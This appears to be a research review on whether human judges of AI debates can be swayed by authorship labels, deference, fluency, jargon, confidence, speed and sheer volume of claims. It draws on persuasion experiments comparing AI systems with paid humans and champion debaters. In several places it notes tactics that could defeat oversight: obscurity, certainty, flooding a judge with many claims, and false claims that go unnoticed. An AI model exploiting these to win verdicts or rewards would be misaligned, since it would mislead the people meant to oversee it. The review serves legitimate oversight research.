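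Other warnings have had mixed results. According to *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people warned that a model was politically biased found it less persuasive. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) used 2,610 participants to test warnings about sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The warnings lowered ratings of the model's objectivity but did little to reduce the influence of its advice.

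### Can people tell who wrote an argument?

People often can't identify an AI author from a short text. When Gallegos and colleagues gave no label, 31% of readers thought an AI had written the message, 39% thought a person had, and the rest were unsure. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), participants read justifications for moral and non-moral choices and guessed whether a person or a language model had written each one. They did better than chance but were right less than 75% of the time.

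Conversation gives people more evidence about whether they are dealing with a machine, but a model can also imitate a person. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), participants exchanged messages with a person and an AI system at the same time for five minutes, then picked the human. When the researchers instructed GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, participants picked it as the human 73% of the time. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot wrote in the polished, fact-filled style people expect of chatbots, which is probably why almost everyone recognised it.

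These results affect how to read experiments that hide who wrote each argument. de Wynter and Yuan noted that people were more critical of arguments when they knew or suspected that AI was involved. If a guess affects a judge as much as a label does, judges who guess correctly would penalise the AI debater, and those who guess wrongly would penalise the human. If a share *p* of the guesses are correct, the net bias against the AI is 2*p* − 1 times the bias under full disclosure. It is zero when 50% of guesses are correct, and half the full bias when 75% are. Anonymous debates therefore compare people and machines more fairly than labelled ones do, but some bias against the AI remains when judges guess better than chance.

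### Deferring to a system that is usually right

A person who checks an AI system's work may instead trust it too much. *Confirmation bias*, by Recchia and colleagues, begins with a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. Bowman and colleagues thought tactics such as cross-examining the model had helped.

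The transcripts suggested a simpler explanation, proposed by Recchia and colleagues, that people answered a question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's. On a test of factual knowledge, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they got the answer right and 5.6 when they got it wrong, and they did best when they sent none. On questions about stories too long to read in the time allowed, where people couldn't already know the answer, the number of messages made no significant difference. This doesn't prove the explanation, because people may also send more messages about harder questions.

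This strategy helps with a weak model but barely helps with a strong one. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of the questions and relies on the model for the rest. If the model gets 70% right, whether or not the person knows the answer, together they get 30% plus 70% of the remaining 70%, or 79%, which is nine points better than the model alone. If the model gets 99% right, the pair scores 99.3%, only 0.3 points better. In both cases, the person never catches an error on a question they couldn't have answered alone, and scalable oversight is meant for those questions.

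Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 106 UK freelancers. Each answered 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. Every question had two possible answers, and participants went through three steps:

1. They said how likely they thought each answer was.
2. They read GPT-4's answer, knowing that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time," and revised their estimate.
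3. They researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using generative AI, and gave a final estimate.

Half the participants also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Participants were right on 74% without the research questions and 73% with them, and the difference wasn't significant. Although each participant spent about 16 hours in total on research, they were no more accurate than if they had accepted all of GPT-4's answers.

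After the research, participants' confidence in GPT-4's answer rose on average even when the answer was wrong, though by less than when it was right. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. One wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided." The research questions were little help. Subject experts judged that only 39% of those written for GPT-4's wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

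Finding no contradiction can be a good reason to become more confident about a single answer, but average confidence across all the wrong answers should not rise. Suppose research exposes 40% of wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one, and a person starts out 75% confident. Their confidence should rise to about 83% if they find nothing and drop to zero if they find the error. Since they find nothing for 60% of the wrong answers, their average confidence across the wrong answers should fall to 60% of 83%, or about 50%. If research never exposed an error, finding nothing would not be evidence that an answer was right, and confidence should stay at 75%.

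Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out and favour evidence for what one already believes. The experiment supports this explanation but doesn't prove it. GPT-4 got only 12 questions wrong, and online sources may have been misleading on some of the same points. Everyone also saw GPT-4's answer before starting the research, so the experiment had no comparison group to show what people would have concluded without it.

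They also note that they didn't test stronger methods such as debate over several turns. Their closest test was a preliminary experiment in which 192 people answered questions with help from GPT-3.5, which scored 75% on its own. People who only talked to the model scored 69%, significantly worse than the model. Those who also read one argument for each answer scored 73%, not significantly different from the model. With four questions per person, the four-point gap between the groups could easily be due to chance.

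### When both debaters are machines

If a judge knows that both debaters are AI systems, the AI label gives neither an advantage, because any distrust of AI applies to both. That distrust might still leave the judge closer to their prior beliefs, though the Airbnb experiment suggests that people may distrust machines less when there is no human to compare them with. Difficulty in recognising AI writing matters only if nobody tells the judge who is debating and the judge mistakes one system for a person.

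A debate judge also knows that both sides are trying to win. This knowledge may make judges harder to persuade than people who meet the same model in an ordinary conversation. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, learning of a chatbot's persuasive purpose halved its influence, but the experiment tested the people the chatbot was trying to persuade, not third-party judges.

Deference can still favour one side if the judge knows which answer the system under review prefers. In the science fiction debates, each debater defended an answer assigned at random, so the judge couldn't tell which one the system preferred. In the version where one player proposes a solution and a critic attacks it, the judge knows which answer is the system's own. A judge who thinks the system is usually right will then start out favouring the proposer.

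That head start is reasonable if it matches the system's record on similar questions, but a judge who relies on it too heavily provides no oversight. Suppose a system answers 100 questions and gets 75 right. A judge who always sides with it is 75% accurate and catches none of its 25 errors. Another judge follows the arguments and is right three times out of four, whether the system is right or wrong. This judge is also 75% accurate but catches about 19 of the errors. Researchers have to report judge accuracy separately for the questions the system got wrong to tell these judges apart.

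Hiding which answer the system prefers would remove that answer's advantage only if the judge can't guess it. Recchia and colleagues use the term "implicit consultancy" for this problem: a judge who believes they know what the system would say is already influenced by it, even if no adviser has spoken. In their example, a judge must decide whether a powerful model is telling the truth when it claims to be aligned with human values, and no debate format can hide which answer the model prefers.

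## Do fluent wording and a confident tone win verdicts?

Even when a judge doesn't know who wrote an argument, its wording can sway the verdict. One reason is processing fluency, or how easy information feels to take in. People tend to rate statements as truer when they find them easier to process.

Ease of processing can come from things unrelated to truth. *Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021) lists the contrast between text and background, the font, the clarity of a recording and the familiarity of a speaker's accent. Phrasing can have a similar effect. *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency* cites an experiment in which people judged rhyming aphorisms more accurate than unrhymed ones.

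Reber and Schwarz (1999) reported a founding experiment in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*. They asked 229 undergraduates to judge whether 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B" were true. Half the statements named obscure cities, so the students often had to guess. Some statements appeared in red or blue, which were easy to read on a white screen, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to read. The students judged statements true more often when the colour was easy to read.

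The effect was small, with the average judgements of truth for easy and hard colours 0.13 standard deviations apart (*d* = 0.13). If those judgements followed a bell curve, a random statement in an easy colour would seem truer than a random one in a hard colour about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if colour made no difference.

Even this small effect may not be reliable. In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) ran two online experiments in which people judged statements shown in high or low colour contrast. People read the high-contrast statements faster, so these were easier to process, but did not judge them to be truer. A sudden switch from hard-to-read to easy-to-read statements, which had mattered in earlier research, made no difference either. After combining their data with published results, Aktepe and Heck concluded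 that the effect may be less robust than researchers had thought.

The evidence for an effect of repetition is firmer. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. People rated statements they had seen before as truer than new ones, with a standardised difference of 0.37 after correcting for small studies' tendency to report larger effects. By the same conversion as before, a repeated statement would seem truer than a new one about 60% of the time.

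Repetition is more relevant to debates than screen colour, which debaters rarely control. But the 60% figure may not carry over to debates, because an opponent can dispute a claim each time it comes up. Ye and colleagues found that the effect of repetition varied widely between studies, partly because some gave people cues to a statement's truth and others didn't.

Relying on fluency is sometimes reasonable. In the published peer reviews of *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, one reviewer pointed out that statements that are easy to process also tend to show good signs of truth, such as coherence and agreement with what a person already knows. People go wrong when they don't notice that the ease comes from something else, such as a clear font. A judge who prefers the argument that is easier to follow may therefore often pick the more coherent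 one, unless the other debater has a better case but explains it badly.

### Long words and jargon

If text gains credibility when it is easy to read, it should lose credibility when it is difficult, but many writers assume the opposite. *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (Oppenheimer, 2006) reports that 86% of 110 Stanford undergraduates polled admitted they had used complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent.

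Oppenheimer took excerpts from six personal statements for graduate study in English. In one version of each, he replaced every noun, verb and adjective with its longest suitable synonym in Microsoft Word's thesaurus, and in another he replaced every third such word. Seventy-one students each read one excerpt and decided whether to admit the applicant. On a scale from −7 (confident rejection) to 7 (confident acceptance), the originals averaged 0.67, the partly altered versions −0.17 and the fully altered versions −2.1.

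Automatic substitution can also make prose clumsy, which might explain the lower ratings. To check, Oppenheimer reversed the procedure and replaced the long words in a sociology dissertation abstract with shorter ones. Readers rated the edited version's author at 4.80 out of 7 for intelligence, compared with 4.26 for the original, which is the opposite of what would happen if substitution itself lowered the ratings. In another experiment, readers of a passage by Descartes rated its author as more intelligent when the translation was simpler, whether or not they knew who had written it.

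These three experiments had between 39 and 85 participants each, and the differences were close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. The size of the penalty is therefore uncertain, although all three results were in the same direction. The penalty also depends on what readers blame for the difficulty. When a text was hard to read for an obvious reason unrelated to the author, readers overcorrected and judged the author more favourably.

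Jargon differs from a needlessly long word because a reader who doesn't know a technical term may assume that it explains something. *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (Cruz and Lombrozo, 2025) reports nine experiments on this with 6,698 people. One example was the question of why some candy gives off light when crushed. A circular explanation was only that crushing the candy can result in visible light. A version with jargon added that "charged leptons collide" and that the light takes the form of electromagnetic waves. A complete explanation described each step, from the static electricity that crushing produces to the release of light.

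Adding jargon to the circular explanations raised average satisfaction from 2.8 to 3.5. Complete explanations scored 4.4 without jargon. Adding jargon to them made no significant difference, but replacing plain words with jargon lowered satisfaction to about 4.0.

According to Cruz and Lombrozo, jargon helped circular explanations because readers assumed that the unfamiliar terms supplied the missing step. Without jargon, readers noticed that something had been left out. Invented words such as "dryholysis" had the same effect as real jargon, so readers can't have been relying on knowledge of the terms. Jargon also made the source seem more expert, but it did this for complete explanations as well, so perceived expertise can't explain why only circular ones benefited.

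The effect shrank when readers tried to explain the phenomenon themselves or to answer a follow-up question that required the missing information. In a debate, the opponent can ask such a question, for example how colliding leptons would produce light. A debater with a real explanation can answer in plain words, but one without it may reply with more jargon, and the judge then has to notice that the question is still unanswered.

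In *How Experts' Use of Medical Technical Jargon in Different Types of Online Health Forums Affects Perceived Information Credibility*, people rated an expert who used a lot of medical jargon as more competent than one who used little, but as having less integrity and goodwill. They found information with heavy jargon more credible in a forum for professionals but less credible in an advice forum.

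*Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science* (2025) found that jargon didn't lower a communicator's credibility or perceived expertise, but that avoiding it made them seem more honest and well-meaning. In an experiment with 650 people, *Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication* (Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues, 2019) found that jargon made information about new technologies harder to process, which increased resistance to persuasion.

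These studies disagree partly because they measured different things. A technical term can raise one rating, whether of satisfaction with the explanation or of the author's perceived intelligence or honesty, while lowering another. The quality of the argument also matters. Jargon helps most when it hides a gap in the argument from someone who doesn't know the terms, in a setting where technical language seems normal. It backfires when plain words would have been enough, or when readers expected an explanation written for them.

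Most of these participants rated a single text, and none had to decide between two sides. Temple Law School's *You Mean He Ran Away From the Car?* describes an experiment that did use third-party judges. Olivia Bullock (2026) gave over 1,000 mock jurors a transcript of expert testimony in a fictional fraud case. One version used terms such as "fraudulent conveyances" and the other used plain equivalents such as "debt transfers."

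Both versions of the testimony contained the same facts, but the jargon made one harder to process. Jurors who found the testimony harder were more likely to vote guilty and less confident in their decisions. Bullock suggests that they may have mistaken their discomfort with the language for suspicion of the defendant. The evidence that difficulty led to guilty votes is weaker than the evidence that jargon caused difficulty, because people who struggle with a transcript may also differ in how readily they convict.

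If the explanation is right, a debater could gain by being obscure, as long as the judge blamed the opponent for the confusion. The judge's low confidence would be a useful warning, but a system that records only the winner would miss this warning.

### When a confident speaker is wrong

People also treat confidence as a sign of knowledge. Price and Stone (2004) called this the confidence heuristic and found that people preferred confident advisers. The Psychonomic Society's *Truth is in the words of the beholder* explains that how accurate an eyewitness's memory seems may likewise depend more on the wording of the testimony than on whether the memory is accurate.

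However, confidence can backfire. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Tenney and colleagues (2007) in which a confident witness lost credibility once an error came to light. An error should damage a confident speaker's credibility more than a cautious speaker's, because it is evidence that the confident speaker's certainty is a poor guide to the truth.

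An invented example shows how much one error can matter. A judge thinks a debater is equally likely to be careful or careless. When they say they are certain, careful debaters are right 95% of the time and careless ones 50% of the time. Before learning anything else, the judge should give a claim the debater calls certain a 72.5% chance of being true.

If the opponent then proves one of these claims false, the chance that the debater is careful falls from 50% to about 9%, and the judge should give the next "certain" claim only a 54% chance of being true. The debater would have lost less credibility by hedging. Suppose careful debaters are right 75% of the time when they say "probably", and careless ones are still right 50% of the time. If the debater had called the false claim probable, the judge should still give the next "certain" claim a 65% chance of being true.

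But if the judge mistakes the false claim for a true one, the debater appears to have been certain and right, and the judge's trust in the next "certain" claim rises to about 79%. The same false claim can therefore lower the judge's trust by 18 points or raise it by seven, depending on whether the judge understands the rebuttal.

Confidence is therefore risky for a dishonest debater only if the opponent can find the error and the judge can recognize it. Any judge can see that two counts don't add up in the dispute over how many primes there are below 1,024, but a lay judge may not be able to tell which of two confident speakers is wrong about a surgical technique.

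### Claude against paid persuaders

Liu, Salvi and colleagues compared a confident AI system with people who had a financial reason to persuade. In their main experiment, 888 people took a quiz of ten two-choice questions on trivia, illusions and forecasts. A fifth of them worked alone, and the rest chatted live with either another person or Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, a random draw decided whether the persuader would argue for the correct answer or the incorrect one.

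Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answer the persuaders were promoting. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and that the advice might not be helpful. They were the people being persuaded, not third-party judges, but their position was close to that of a judge in consultancy, with an adviser who argued for the wrong answer about half the time.

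When Claude argued for an answer, quiz takers chose it 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. People working alone got 70.2% of the questions right. When the persuader argued for the correct answer, accuracy rose to 82.4% with Claude and 78.0% with a person. When the persuader argued for the incorrect answer, accuracy fell to 55.1% with Claude and 62.4% with a person.

Averaged across good and bad advice, people's accuracy was about 69% with Claude and 70% with a human persuader, almost the same as for people who had no help. Because Claude was more persuasive, its good advice helped more and its bad advice did more harm, and these effects roughly cancelled out. An accurate adviser who was equally persuasive would have helped, but persuasiveness itself did not help people tell good advice from bad.

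Claude began the quiz about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders, but its lead shrank by roughly a point with each question, while the human persuaders' influence stayed steady. The decline came mainly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer, where people's willingness to follow it fell by about 1.6 points per question. There was no significant decline when it argued for the right answer.

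Part of the decline may have come from quiz takers noticing the persuader's errors. Liu, Salvi and colleagues looked for cases in which a quiz taker stayed at least 80% confident in the correct answer while the persuader argued against it. After such a case, people chose Claude's suggested answer 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. With human persuaders, the figures were 59.1% and 60.0%, a difference that was not significant.

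The researchers didn't assign these experiences at random, and people who recognise a false argument may already be more knowledgeable or sceptical. But if that were the whole explanation, they should also have been less willing to follow human persuaders. The contrast therefore somewhat supports the idea that people learned to distrust Claude in particular. Another Claude model counted more repeated rhetorical features in Claude's conversations than in the human ones, so people may also have grown tired of Claude's style.

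The quiz takers could catch these errors because they already felt sure of the answer. An opponent in a debate could help them catch errors on questions they were unsure about. The experiment had no opponent, so it can't show how often this would work.

Liu, Salvi and colleagues also ran a follow-up with the model DeepSeek-V3 as the persuader. On the types of question that both experiments used, quiz takers followed DeepSeek-V3 62.6% of the time overall and human persuaders 59.3% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. The gap was larger, and significant, when the persuader promoted the wrong answer (34.7% against 28.2%). The human figures came from the first experiment, so differences between the two groups of quiz takers may have affected the comparison.

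### Do words of conviction explain the AI advantage?

Apart from the difference in confidence, Claude wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for the human persuaders, and used longer sentences and harder words. Its text scored at an eighth-grade reading level on one standard formula, while the human text scored between third and fourth grade. Liu, Salvi and colleagues suggest that the more sophisticated style may have signalled expertise. This doesn't contradict Oppenheimer's results, because most adults can easily read text at an eighth-grade level.

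To look for the source of Claude's advantage, Liu, Salvi and colleagues counted three kinds of words. Maximizers, such as "completely" and "totally", express the highest possible degree. Boosters, such as "deeply", express a high degree. Hedges, such as "maybe" and "probably", express caution. The researchers then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step:

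1. They estimated how much more often Claude used a kind of word than people did, relative to the length of the text.
2. They estimated how much more often quiz takers chose the promoted answer when the persuader used more of those words.
3. They multiplied the two estimates to get the part of Claude's advantage that passed through those words.

In an analysis that included hedges, boosters, maximizers, message length and emotional tone, only maximizers explained a statistically significant part of Claude's advantage over people, about 1.4 of roughly 7.9 percentage points (18%). Claude also used fewer hedges and boosters than people did, but neither difference explained its lead. The estimate for message length was larger, at 4.8 points, but its 95% confidence interval ran from −1.4 to 10.9, so it is unclear whether length mattered.

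*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a later set of experiments with almost 19,000 conversations. The AI systems used fewer maximizers, boosters and hedges than the human persuaders. Adjusting for all three didn't reduce the AI systems' persuasive advantage, which Hackenburg and colleagues attribute mainly to the amount of information the systems delivered.

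These results conflict less than they seem to. Maximizers can explain an AI system's lead only if the system uses more of them than people do and they make its messages more persuasive. Claude used more in the quiz, but the AI systems in the later experiments used fewer, so maximizers couldn't have given those systems an advantage even if each maximizer made a message slightly more persuasive. The two studies largely agree on boosters and hedges. Claude also used fewer of both than people did, and the difference didn't explain its lead.

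Even in the quiz, maximizers explained less than one fifth of Claude's advantage. Length may account for much of the rest, since its estimated effect is large, but that estimate is uncertain. The quiz results are therefore compatible with Claude having an advantage mostly because it says more and only slightly because it sounds certain.

The tasks may explain why the AI systems differed in their use of maximizers. Liu, Salvi and colleagues used questions with two possible answers, and a persuader who has to defend a wrong answer to a trivia question may have little to offer except sounding certain. Hackenburg and colleagues used discussions of UK policy, which give persuaders more facts to use, and told the models to persuade by providing information. They also used newer models and compared them with a wider range of people, including champion debaters. Any of these differences could have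 changed how often the AI systems and the people used emphatic words, and no experiment has tested them separately.

Neither study randomly varied the wording. A persuader may write "definitely" more often when it has a strong argument, so the argument might be what persuades the judge, not the word. Another reason for caution is that DeepSeek used maximizers more often than Claude but was less persuasive overall. The analysis suggested that DeepSeek's emphatic style helped it but something else about its messages made them less persuasive. The researchers couldn't identify what.

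A cleaner test would show third-party judges the same argument with and without words such as "absolutely", and would also let them hear an opponent. Without an opponent, the test would miss the main risk of sounding certain, which is that someone will show the judge that the speaker was wrong.

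## Do speed and volume of argument win?

Psychologists studied speed first, in spoken arguments. In 1976, Norman Miller and colleagues tried to persuade people that caffeine was bad for them. The message was more persuasive at 195 words per minute than at 102, according to PsyBlog's *Talking Fast May Be A Sign Of Intelligence And Has Other Advantages* (2022). Miller's experiments were also among several that linked fast talking to credibility.

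Later results conflicted. Guyer, Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues (2024), in *Vocal Speed and Processing of Persuasive Messages*, review studies in which fast speech persuaded people, backfired, or made no overall difference. Differences in method explain some of the conflict. For example, Miller asked speakers to talk fast or slowly, which can also change their pitch and volume. Speed also seems to have two simultaneous effects that can work against each other.

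Smith and Shaffer (1995) played people messages with strong or weak arguments at either 180 or 220 words per minute. At the faster speed, argument strength had less effect on listeners' agreement. Fast speakers also seemed more credible, which raised agreement among listeners to whom the topic was moderately relevant but not among those to whom it was highly relevant. Speed can therefore act as a cue to credibility, and it can also leave listeners too little time to scrutinise the arguments.

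Less scrutiny of fast speech helps speakers with weak arguments and harms those with strong ones. Moore and colleagues (1986) found this pattern, and Guyer and colleagues cite Smith and Shaffer's 1991 experiments as further support. Suppose, with invented numbers, that speaking fast lowers agreement with a strong case from 70% to 60% and raises agreement with a weak one from 40% to 50%. For someone judging between the two speakers, the stronger case's lead shrinks from 30 points to ten. A researcher who tested only weak arguments would conclude that speaking fast makes people more persuasive, and one who tested only strong arguments would conclude the opposite.

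Most of these researchers compared only two speeds. In six studies with 3,958 people, Guyer and colleagues tested a wider range, changing the speed digitally without altering the rest of the voice. As speech sped up from a slow pace, listeners thought harder about the message and were more influenced by the strength of its arguments. Beyond a certain speed, these effects levelled off or reversed. Guyer and colleagues suggest that slow speech bores and tires people, while very fast speech is hard to follow. A brisk speaker may therefore get more careful attention than a slow one, and a speaker with a weak case might do better to talk too fast for listeners to examine the arguments closely.

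### Debates in which silence counts as agreement

Some competitive debaters speak much faster than the speakers in these experiments. In American policy debate, two teams of two students argue over a proposal. A former high-school debater told the USC Digital Folklore Archives that speakers read out evidence at 300 to 400 words per minute, a practice called spreading. According to Sounding Out!, a blog about sound, the limit for passive comprehension is around 210 words per minute.

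Main speeches last eight minutes and rebuttals last five, according to *Debate 101* (Smelko and Smelko, 2013). At 340 words per minute, a main speech could contain 2,720 words, compared with 1,200 at a more ordinary 150. Judges keep up by taking shorthand notes of every argument and reply. Teams may also share their documents so that others can read along, since people read faster than they can listen.

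Speaking fast helps debaters because, by convention, judges treat an unanswered argument as conceded, however bad it is. The 3NR's *Why Do Debaters Speak So Fast* (2020) reprints a description of this from *The Topeka School*, a novel by the former champion debater Ben Lerner. One fictional debater, reading at 340 words per minute, argues that a plan on child support would overburden the courts, leading to civil collapse, which would lead to nuclear war. An ordinary listener could dismiss this argument without hearing a reply, but under the convention the other team has to spend time answering it.

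Suppose a team makes 12 arguments and its opponents have time to answer nine. The judge then counts the other three as established, even if the judge found them unconvincing or didn't follow them well. Debaters adapted to this incentive. *The 1990s and the Evolution of Debate* counts 192 quotations in the 1984 final of the US National Debate Tournament, about twice as many as 11 years earlier. Smelko and Smelko write that top debaters have become "more argument making machines than persuasive persuaders."

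The same speech can fail in front of a judge who doesn't follow the convention. In Lerner's novel, lay judges complain about fast delivery, and highly ranked teams lose early rounds because they misread their judges. Speed may not predict who wins even among practised judges. Researchers who expected faster speakers to do better at tournaments found no evidence that they did. This may be because speed gives neither team an advantage when both speak fast.

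A related tactic outside tournaments is the Gish gallop, named after the creationist Duane Gish. The speaker makes so many dubious points that an opponent can't rebut them all in the time available. It works because a false claim usually takes longer to refute than to state. AI systems can produce claims in clear prose faster than any human debater.

### AI systems against champion debaters

Hackenburg and colleagues published their comparison of human and AI persuaders in June 2026 and revised it in November. Across four experiments, 6,923 persuadees held 18,978 typed conversations. The researchers registered their plans before collecting data, and they didn't tell persuadees whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

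In the first three experiments, persuaders argued for one of ten positions on UK policy. The people they tried to persuade rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared the shift with that of people who had chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The two sides took strict turns, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included members of the public, world championship debaters and professional canvassers, and they competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

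The AI systems beat the elite debaters by 4.6 points, or by 6.0 counting only the experiment in which those debaters took part. When the researchers compared each of 318 human persuaders with the AI systems, three appeared significantly better, fewer than the 16 or so expected by chance, so the lead didn't depend on a few poor debaters lowering the human average. The systems also led by more with persuadees who knew less about an issue (7.0 points at the 25th percentile of knowledge and 5.4 at the 75th), which matters for oversight because the judge is usually the person who knows least.

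The human persuaders' choice of strategy doesn't explain the gap. They reported relying more on stories, their partner's values or careful listening than on facts in 71% of their conversations, but they were no more persuasive in these than in the fact-based ones.

In the second experiment, the researchers gave elite debaters a coaching tool. The debaters could practise against the AI system that had beaten them, review their own results and see what the system would have written at important moments. They still lost by 4.1 points.

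The researchers also slowed the AI down. They aimed for an average of 51 words per message and a 92-second delay before each reply, both based on the elite debaters. Telling a model to write 51 words didn't reliably produce 51 words, so each day they adjusted the length they asked for:

ℓ = (*E* − *p* · *M*) / (1 − *p*)

Here *E* is the debaters' average length, *M* is the model's average so far, and *p* is the share of conversations already collected. If a model had averaged 57 words halfway through, the next target would be (51 − 0.5 × 57) / 0.5, or 45. This method matched averages, so individual messages could still be long or short.

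| Persuader | Words per message | Delay before replying | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 |
| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 second | – |

When limited to human length and pace, the AI was about as persuasive as the coached debaters. Elite debaters produced about 34 words per minute, including time to read, think and type. The interface may have slowed them slightly, because the researchers disabled pasting to keep out AI-generated text and didn't let people type while waiting for a reply. In real text conversations, a campaigner could paste prepared answers.

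In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The researchers had told the AI to give concrete facts about what donations achieve, so this result also fits the idea that information persuades.

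### Months later

In September 2026, the researchers contacted the persuadees again. In the policy experiments, 2,782 of them rated their attitudes five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The AI still led by 1.5 points (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 2.4). The researchers hadn't registered this follow-up in advance. In the donation experiment, they found no lasting effect from either kind of persuader.

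The follow-up is mild evidence against the idea that the AI won by preventing thought. The AI's long, instant messages may have given persuadees less chance to think of objections, much as fast speech does. But attitudes that people adopt without much thought tend to fade sooner, and the AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the human persuaders did (14% and 5%). The evidence is only mild because so little of either effect remained.

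The decay would help little in a debate used for oversight, because the judge gives a verdict right after the exchange, when the effect is largest. That verdict may become a training reward before the judge has had time to reconsider.

### Does the number of claims explain the lead?

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's advantage came from the number of factual claims it could make. They used an automated system to extract checkable claims and fact-check them with web searches. The unrestricted AI made about 37 such claims per conversation, and the restricted AI about 12.

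The persuadees' ratings fit this explanation. Restricting the AI lowered their ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they felt they had learned by about 12 points each. Their ratings of enjoyment and of how well the AI understood them fell by only about half as much, and the restricted AI seemed more human to them.

Across 13 groups of conversations with human or AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The researchers used a logarithmic scale, on which going from four claims to 12 has the same effect as going from 12 to 36. Each extra claim therefore adds less than the one before. If claims explained the whole 4.2-point difference between the restricted and unrestricted AI, the thirteenth claim would add about 0.3 points and the thirty-seventh about 0.1.

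After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, they found no clear difference between AI and human persuaders. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than word count did, so padding a message wouldn't necessarily have the same effect as adding claims. The Decoder's *AI persuades best by overwhelming people with information* describes an earlier study, also led by Hackenburg, with nearly 77,000 British participants. The volume of information mattered most in that study too, even though some of it was false.

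The researchers assigned persuadees at random to the restricted or the unrestricted AI, so the restrictions did reduce persuasion. But the restrictions changed length and speed together, and separating their effects would also require testing long, delayed replies and short, instant ones. Length seems more likely to matter, since persuadees can take their time reading an instant reply, but a 92-second wait might still bore them or make them less attentive. Short messages also leave less room for explanations and examples, which could persuade people without increasing the number of claims.

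The analysis of claims is correlational. People who were already interested may have stayed longer, heard more claims and been easier to convince. Averages across 13 groups also hide most of the variation between individuals, so the 89% figure doesn't show how well the number of claims predicts whether a given person changes their mind. An experiment that varied the number of claims but kept the number of words the same would be a better test.

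If the number of claims does matter, it could be for several reasons. Each claim might make the case a little more persuasive, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person. People may also treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. The last explanation would be the most worrying for a judge, because a debater could exploit it by adding claims that the judge never considers individually.

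### People don't notice the false claims

The psychologist Tom Stafford, quoted in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026), is more hopeful. He argues that if facts are what persuade people, this is good news about human reasonableness. In his view, what a persuader can reasonably claim about reality will ultimately limit what anyone can be persuaded of.

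That limit works only if someone notices when a claim is false. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with how strongly persuadees felt that their partner had lied or made things up. Differences in accuracy therefore accounted for about a quarter of one percent of the differences in suspicion. Persuadees also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

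The total number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion between groups, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. The researchers take this to suggest that people are persuaded by how many claims they hear, accurate or not. The comparison is weak evidence by itself, because with only 13 groups the gap could be due to chance, and because the total includes every accurate claim. The correlation of 0.05 is better evidence, since it concerns what individual people noticed.

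But the people being persuaded had little reason to look for errors. They received no reward for being right, many of the questions depended on values, and nobody pointed out the mistakes. A paid judge in a debate has more reason to look for errors, and an opponent who can point them out. The experiments show how poorly people screen claims when alone with a persuader, which is a starting point for estimating how well a judge would do.

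### What a judge can check in 14 minutes

Judges can read written arguments at their own pace, whereas a listener who falls behind can't slow the speaker down. A judge could in principle read a 294-word argument as carefully as a 54-word one, but the time needed makes this difficult.

A judge who reads 240 words per minute needs about 74 seconds to read an AI reply of 294 words and about 14 seconds to read an elite debater's reply of 54 words. Over six replies, the judge spends a little over seven minutes reading the AI and less than a minute and a half reading the debater. The judge also has 95 seconds to think while waiting for each of the debater's replies, but has to choose to stop and think when judging the AI.

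Checking claims takes longer than reading them. If each claim takes two minutes to check, 12 claims take 24 minutes and 37 take 74. Both are longer than the typical 14-minute conversation, but a judge willing to spend an hour could check all 12 claims and not all 37.

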